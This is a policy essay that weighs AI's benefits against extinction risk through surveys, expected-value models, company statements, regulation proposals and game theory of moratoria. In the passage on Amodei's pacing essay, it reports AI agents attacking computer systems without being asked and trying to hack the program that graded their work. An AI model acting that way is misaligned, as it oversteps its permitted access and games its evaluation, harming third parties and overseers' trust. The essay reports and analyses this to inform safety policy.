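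Refusing this trade is extremely cautious by Bostrom's arithmetic. A person with 40 years left who accepted a 1 per cent chance of death in return for 20 extra years would lose 0.4 expected years and gain 19.8. His formula would justify a risk of up to 33 per cent for the same 20 years.

People may refuse because they care about more than their own lifespan, such as their children's survival. They may also doubt the odds that an expected-value calculation takes for granted. Only 23 per cent of the Australians surveyed trusted technology companies to ensure that AI was safe, so respondents may not believe that the benefits would arrive or that the risk would be as low as 1 per cent.

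Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to lower the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay would prevent about 360 million expected deaths. About 620 million people would die of ordinary causes during the delay. If we count only deaths among people now alive, the delay is worthwhile unless AI would have prevented more than about 58 per cent of those 620 million deaths.

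Noetel doesn't mention telling respondents about deaths during the delay, and support might have been lower if they had considered them. Most respondents would support even a 50-year delay, though many of them would be dead before it ended. Either they care a great deal about later generations or they didn't think about what they would personally give up.

People also differ widely around the average. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and each extra point was associated with a 0.2-point rise in agreement that AI development should continue. This fits Jones's suspicion that AI entrepreneurs accept more risk than most people, and suggests that their preferences are a poor guide to what everyone else would choose.

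### Why a cure may not be enough

Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI*, argues that people fear becoming unnecessary and losing control over their own lives, and that better health can't compensate for that. She thinks the many supporters of AI who hope that curing cancer would win over the public misunderstand this worry. Teslo has a background in biology and calls curing disease a noble mission, but says it would not be worth the "permanent deprecation of most humans' existence".

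Teslo reads the fear of job loss in the Anthropic survey as partly a fear of losing status, belonging and a role in society. She cites a poll in which Americans strongly preferred new, well-paid jobs to government income support. The result fits her explanation, but people may also prefer jobs because they expect the government to cut the payments later.

She suspects that opposition to data centres has similar roots, although people usually attribute it to the centres' use of water and electricity. The AI Policy Institute's poll offers some support. It found that 57 per cent of voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no special rules for AI. This fell to 38 per cent when the data centre came with AI safety rules and job protections such as retraining, even though the offer included nothing about water or electricity.

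Her argument matters because the models usually include only benefits from AI that "works". In Jones's model, halving mortality and raising growth to 10 per cent gives a cutoff of 29 per cent when γ is 2. If losing control over their lives made every year with AI worth 20 per cent less to people, the cutoff would fall to about 11 per cent. With a loss of 29 per cent, no risk would be acceptable.

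Teslo's objection doesn't apply to every cure. A cancer drug discovered with a narrow AI system doesn't take away anyone's job or vote, and surveys suggest that people would welcome it, since curing disease is popular in all of them. Not everyone would agree with her about the worst case either. Someone with terminal cancer might gladly accept a smaller role in society in exchange for 20 more years with their family.

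### What opinion data can settle

In a Roy Morgan survey, one in four Australians said that AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years. This is evidence of how worried they are, but the public can't tell how likely AI is to kill everyone. AI researchers know more about the technology, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

Surveys are more useful for finding out what people value, such as how much they care about future generations. Even then, it isn't obvious which answer to use, because most British participants didn't find extinction uniquely bad until they read about the future it would prevent. An answer people give after considering the main consequences deserves more weight than their first reaction, as long as the information is balanced. A persuasive speaker can also change people's estimates of the risk. *Views on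 AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the median estimate among 89 people at a Harvard event rose from 50 to 70 per cent after they heard the arguments.

A better survey would ask randomly chosen groups about different levels of risk, from perhaps 0.1 to 20 per cent, and different benefits. It would specify whether the catastrophe meant extinction, how many people would die during a delay, and which benefits narrower AI could provide without the danger. If support barely changed as the risk rose from 1 to 20 per cent, the answers would reflect people's general attitude to AI more than their willingness to make a particular trade.

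Researchers would also need to survey people whose lives differ from the average Australian's or American's. Jones's model suggests that poor people might accept more risk, and Bostrom's model suggests that old and sick people should want superintelligence sooner. Surveys of farmers in Malawi or cancer patients could test whether they agree.

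## How do governments and companies weigh the two in practice?

Governments and AI companies have had to decide how fast to move on AI without knowing what risks farmers or cancer patients would accept. Their public statements mostly mention both the promise and the danger but rarely quantify either. The statements differ most in their predictions of what will happen if nobody slows down.

### Four public statements

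In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They wrote of AI's "enormous global opportunities" and its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and favoured regulation that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". They didn't specify how a government should choose when it can't do both, which may be why so many could sign.

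At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He didn't dismiss safety altogether, but he thought excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. He also distrusted large companies that ask for safety rules, because the rules might protect them from competitors.

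The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Its signatories began by acknowledging that AI tools might bring unprecedented health and prosperity. They expected people to keep using narrower AI in the meantime, so a ban would not mean giving up the technology altogether.

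Critics thought the real alternative was Chinese superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the statement appeared. The signatories hadn't asked for a ban only in the United States, so the objection depends on a worldwide ban being impossible.

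In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research. They were asking for less than a ban. A government with such tools could decide later whether to use them, so even someone who thinks the danger is remote might want them developed.

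### Amodei's call to slow down

The most important dispute about pacing began in September 2026 with Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has personal reasons to want this soon, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

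One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

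He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Counting only deaths, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.8 percentage points is enough to justify a year's delay, so he could be right to want the delay even if he greatly overestimated what the research would achieve.

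Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord was voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

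On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, accept outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. If a model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, its developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

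Anthropic also took some steps alone. For its next model, it delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

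Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great and safe AI is possible. He objects to treating AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, as Jones's models do, because developers can lower the risk by being careful. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz says Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify racing to superintelligence to set a good example.

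On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave a different reason for restraint. They wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should give people more power over their lives, which is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far superintelligence surpasses people. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), they argued that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to make unlimited superintelligence acceptable.

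### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, calculated how much these measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay, so pretraining can presumably use better methods when it starts.

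Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, and each one delays the use of that model in building its successor.

| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

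If the six weeks made Anthropic's model much harder to steal, they lowered the risk even though they delayed dangerous AI by only two or three days. The delay also sacrifices very little of AI's benefit. Even if advanced AI would have saved everyone who dies during those two or three days, lowering the chance of extinction by about one in 20,000 would justify the delay. For the 60- to 90-day wait, a reduction of about 0.3 percentage points would be enough.

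Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He also prefers capping the computing power companies use for AI research to blocking models after they become dangerous, because people will always be able to dispute whether a particular model is safe enough.

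### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, told AI companies in September to slow down if they wanted to. He wrote that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He refused to suspend competition law so that they could "form a cartel", and opposed making them seek approval for new models. He thinks market pressure and product liability, which lets people sue over harmful products, already discipline them.

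He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that testing and audits are fixed costs, which large companies can afford but start-ups can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 40 per cent at one with $50 million.

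Whether this happens depends on which companies the law covers. In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would regulate any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover more small companies every year. Congress could raise the threshold or exempt companies with low revenue. But better training methods make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations more capable each year, so an exemption that is safe now may become unsafe later.

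Liability is a weaker answer to existential risk, because nobody can sue after extinction. It also stops working for disasters far smaller than extinction. At $10 million a life, a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, more than any company could pay. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, it has too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz quotes him on this with approval.

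The sides differ on almost every item in the comparison:

| | Benefit of slowing down | Cost of slowing down | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Time for safety work to catch up | Later cures; a smaller lead over authoritarian states | AI may improve faster than people can learn to control it |
| OpenAI | People keep control of their future | Less capable AI than companies could build | Even well-meaning AI may be beyond control |
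| Sacks | Small, because fears of AI are "a panic" | Start-ups fail and large companies form a cartel | Customers and courts discipline developers |
| Lifland | Years in which to solve alignment | China may catch up if it doesn't slow down too | Companies build superintelligence that nobody can align |

Sacks used the word "panic" in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His position makes sense if the danger is small, because the main effect of regulation is then the burden on start-ups. If the danger is anywhere near Amodei's estimate, losing some start-ups is a minor harm by comparison.

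### Does talk of extinction crowd out other problems?

In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse but complains that the subject takes all the attention, leaving little room to discuss jobs or schools. Governments could, for example, encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. He thinks the benefits are neglected too, such as AI's potential to give every child a tutor even as it damages schools.

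Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in 2025, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is reassuring about the public, but Mollick may still be right about politicians, who can pass only a few laws a year. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were asking Congress for laws about losing control of AI, while no comparable group was asking it to protect trainees' jobs.

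Some measures would help with both. A company's internal evaluators could look for signs that a model encourages delusions as well as signs that it deceives its developers. But a 90-day wait before a model works on its successor would not help a customer-support agent whose employer replaces her with a model already on sale.

### How American regulators count deaths

If a US agency wrote a major rule on AI, it would have to compare the costs and benefits in dollars. A 1993 executive order requires this, and in January 2025 Trump told agencies to return to the 2003 version of the instructions, Circular A-4. Agencies multiply the number of deaths a rule should prevent by the value of a statistical life. They focus on people living in the United States and give little weight to the other 96 per cent of humanity. They also show the results at discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent,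 a death in 50 years counts for about a thirtieth as much as a death today.

When an agency considers a rule to prevent a rare catastrophe, it multiplies the damage by the probability. If nobody can estimate the probability, officials can work out how much the rule would have to reduce it to justify the rule's cost. The Department of Homeland Security has used this break-even method for rules against terrorism, because past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

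Suppose a 90-day wait for new models cost the American economy $100 billion. About 760,000 Americans die in 90 days, and if earlier AI would have saved 1 per cent of them, 7,600 people would also die because of the wait. At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $76 billion, which brings the total to $176 billion. Extinction would kill about 340 million Americans, a loss of $3,400 trillion at the same rate, so the wait would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least one in 19,000.

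The method lets an agency count the cures lost to a delay and the deaths prevented by it in the same calculation. But it doesn't show whether the delay would lower the risk by one in 19,000 or one in a million, and officials who disagreed about that could reach opposite conclusions.

A rule that passed this test might still not be adopted, because Trump's order of January 2025 also requires agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs, however large its benefits. Rules on national security are exempt, and an administration that wanted to regulate advanced AI might use that exemption.

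### Limits that benefits can't raise

Regulators of dangerous industries often begin by setting a maximum risk:

| Activity | Highest risk allowed or aimed for |
|---|---|
| Working in a dangerous job in Britain | 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year |
| Living near a dangerous site in Britain | 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year |
| An accident at a British site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
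| Damage to the core of a US nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner's system | About 1 in a billion per hour of flight |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats risks above its limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below the limits, a company must keep making the site safer until further improvements would cost grossly more than they are worth. Unlike the Executive's limits, Jones's model allows a large enough benefit to justify almost any risk.

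Most estimates of the risk from AI are far above these limits. A 5 per cent chance of extinction within a century, the median estimate among AI researchers, is about one in 2,000 a year, or five times the British limit for people near a dangerous site. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is over 100 times that limit. Regulators also set stricter limits when more people could die, and none of these standards was written for an accident that could kill everyone.

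Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that accepting even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be wholly inconsistent with how societies manage other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

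People who favour speed can point to medicine, where regulators approve a cancer drug that kills some patients if it saves many more. Superintelligence might cure diseases as a drug does, but like a reactor it endangers the public, not only patients. A society can also do without any one reactor more easily than a cure for ageing, so advocates of speed have some reason to want a less strict limit on risk, but they would still need to explain why the limit should be hundreds of times higher.

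### What the companies' own policies allow

The large AI companies have written safety frameworks that set out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of danger. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon needs strong safeguards before release. A model that could pose a more extreme threat also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's framework also links safeguards to dangerous capabilities. On paper, a potential benefit such as a cure for cancer does not allow either company to release an unsafe model.

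The policies are more flexible about competition. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe in advance. Its leaders argued that stopping while others continued would help less careful companies take the lead.

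In practice, the companies compare the danger of their own model with the danger they expect if they hold back. This reasoning is sound if another company would release an equally dangerous system anyway. But if several companies reason this way at once, each citing the others, they are in the prisoner's dilemma that Jones describes.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and proceed only if a model stays below that level by a safety margin. Loss of control is one of the risks they must assess. The code works more like Britain's limits than like cost-benefit analysis, except that each company proposes its own limit. A company that expected enormous benefits could choose a high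 limit, though it would have to justify its choice to European officials.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they would use different procedures to decide which models are too dangerous.

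| Proposal | How it would control dangerous models |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | The government could block a model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

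The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. A company that needs approval can't release its model until it satisfies the regulator. If the government merely has the power to block a model, the company can release it unless officials make a case for stopping it. Without binding standards, officials would also have to decide case by case how much danger is too much, and a company could more easily call their decision arbitrary.

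Approval before release would do little about a model that is dangerous while its developer is still using it privately. This gap matters because in the usual extinction scenario, companies use unreleased AI to build better AI. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to filling it, with evaluators who could see what happens inside companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is as long as Gan's full-speed scenario allows for the transition from automated programming to AI that beats the best experts.

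All of the procedures still require judgment. Lifland expects arguments over almost every decision to block a model because risk assessment is still so poor. He supports the power to block models anyway, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits in the public's interest.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

AI companies could agree to stop, as Sacks says, but competition law makes formal agreements risky, and a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. It bears these losses itself, while the safety benefits of its restraint are spread over 8 billion people.

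Countries face a similar problem. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a government that cared only about its own citizens would count about 4 per cent of the lives saved by restraint. That might still be reason enough for restraint, since the government would value those lives highly. The larger problem is that a rival can cancel the benefit by continuing development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped alone, the world might face the same danger less than a year later.

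A country that slows down alone could even make the world less safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower keeps racing, a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that one happens somewhere. The wait slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable, so both countries are developing very dangerous systems at about the same time.

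### When a moratorium is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to test the common conclusion that each country will race towards superintelligence whatever the other does. They show that it holds only under certain conditions. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause for maximum safety. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state. If its rival wins safely, it gets less, or nothing if the winner takes everything. If either state loses control of superintelligence, both suffer a loss of C. A state has a 15 per cent chance of causing this if it races and no chance if it pauses.

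A simplified version shows how the severity of a catastrophe changes the decision. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins nine times out of ten. The racing state then has a 76.5 per cent chance of winning safely (0.9 × 0.85) and a 13.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (0.9 × 0.15). The table gives the first state's expected result.

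| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| It races | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is below about 2, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, even though both would be better off if they both paused. If C is between about 2 and 22, each state wants to do whatever the other does. Both prefer a shared pause, but neither will pause unless it trusts the other to do the same. If C is above about 22, each state would pause even if its rival raced, because racing adds to a danger that would destroy it too.

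A shared pause therefore becomes stable once catastrophe is about twice as bad as victory is good. Most people would say extinction is much worse than that. But the result depends on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys with a range of answers. If the risk were 5 per cent, the two thresholds would rise from about 2 to about 8 and from about 22 to about 75.

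In the full model, one state can be ahead of the other. The leader may then pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. Rapid progress in AI may therefore make agreement harder by removing that doubt, even as it makes the danger more obvious.

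Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is small but growing, because experts and the public are increasingly worried. This evidence is indirect, since the game depends on how a few leaders in Washington and Beijing see the danger. Trump's voluntary accord does not suggest that he thinks losing control of AI would be worse than losing the race.

### Checking that the other side has stopped

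If each country would pause as long as the other did, the problem becomes how to verify that both have. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². By 2025, developers had already trained several models above the upper limit. Inspectors would track AI chips and require anyone with more than 16 of the most powerful ones (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep them in monitored buildings.

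Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have costs. The United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They accept that the treaty could also give authoritarian governments more power, but they think the present course is worse in that respect. They would keep today's safe uses of AI, so the main loss would be some of the benefits that only more capable systems could bring.

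Such a treaty might also become harder to enforce over time. In Gan's model, a country that secretly breaks the agreement can at first catch up with a paused leader in 12 months. If both countries keep adding chips, that time falls to less than six months after two years, so the other side has less time to notice and respond. Monitoring must then become more intensive, until it costs more than one of the countries thinks the agreement is worth.

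In Gan's example, the agreement can last for 18.9 months. Doing safety research together during the pause extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth signing. The numbers are illustrative and leave out the risk that inspectors would learn military secrets, a risk that has made many governments reluctant to accept inspections in the past.

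The AI Futures Project's preferred plan includes a five-year pause, nearly twice as long as the longest of these. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or a limit on how many chips each country could add during the pause.
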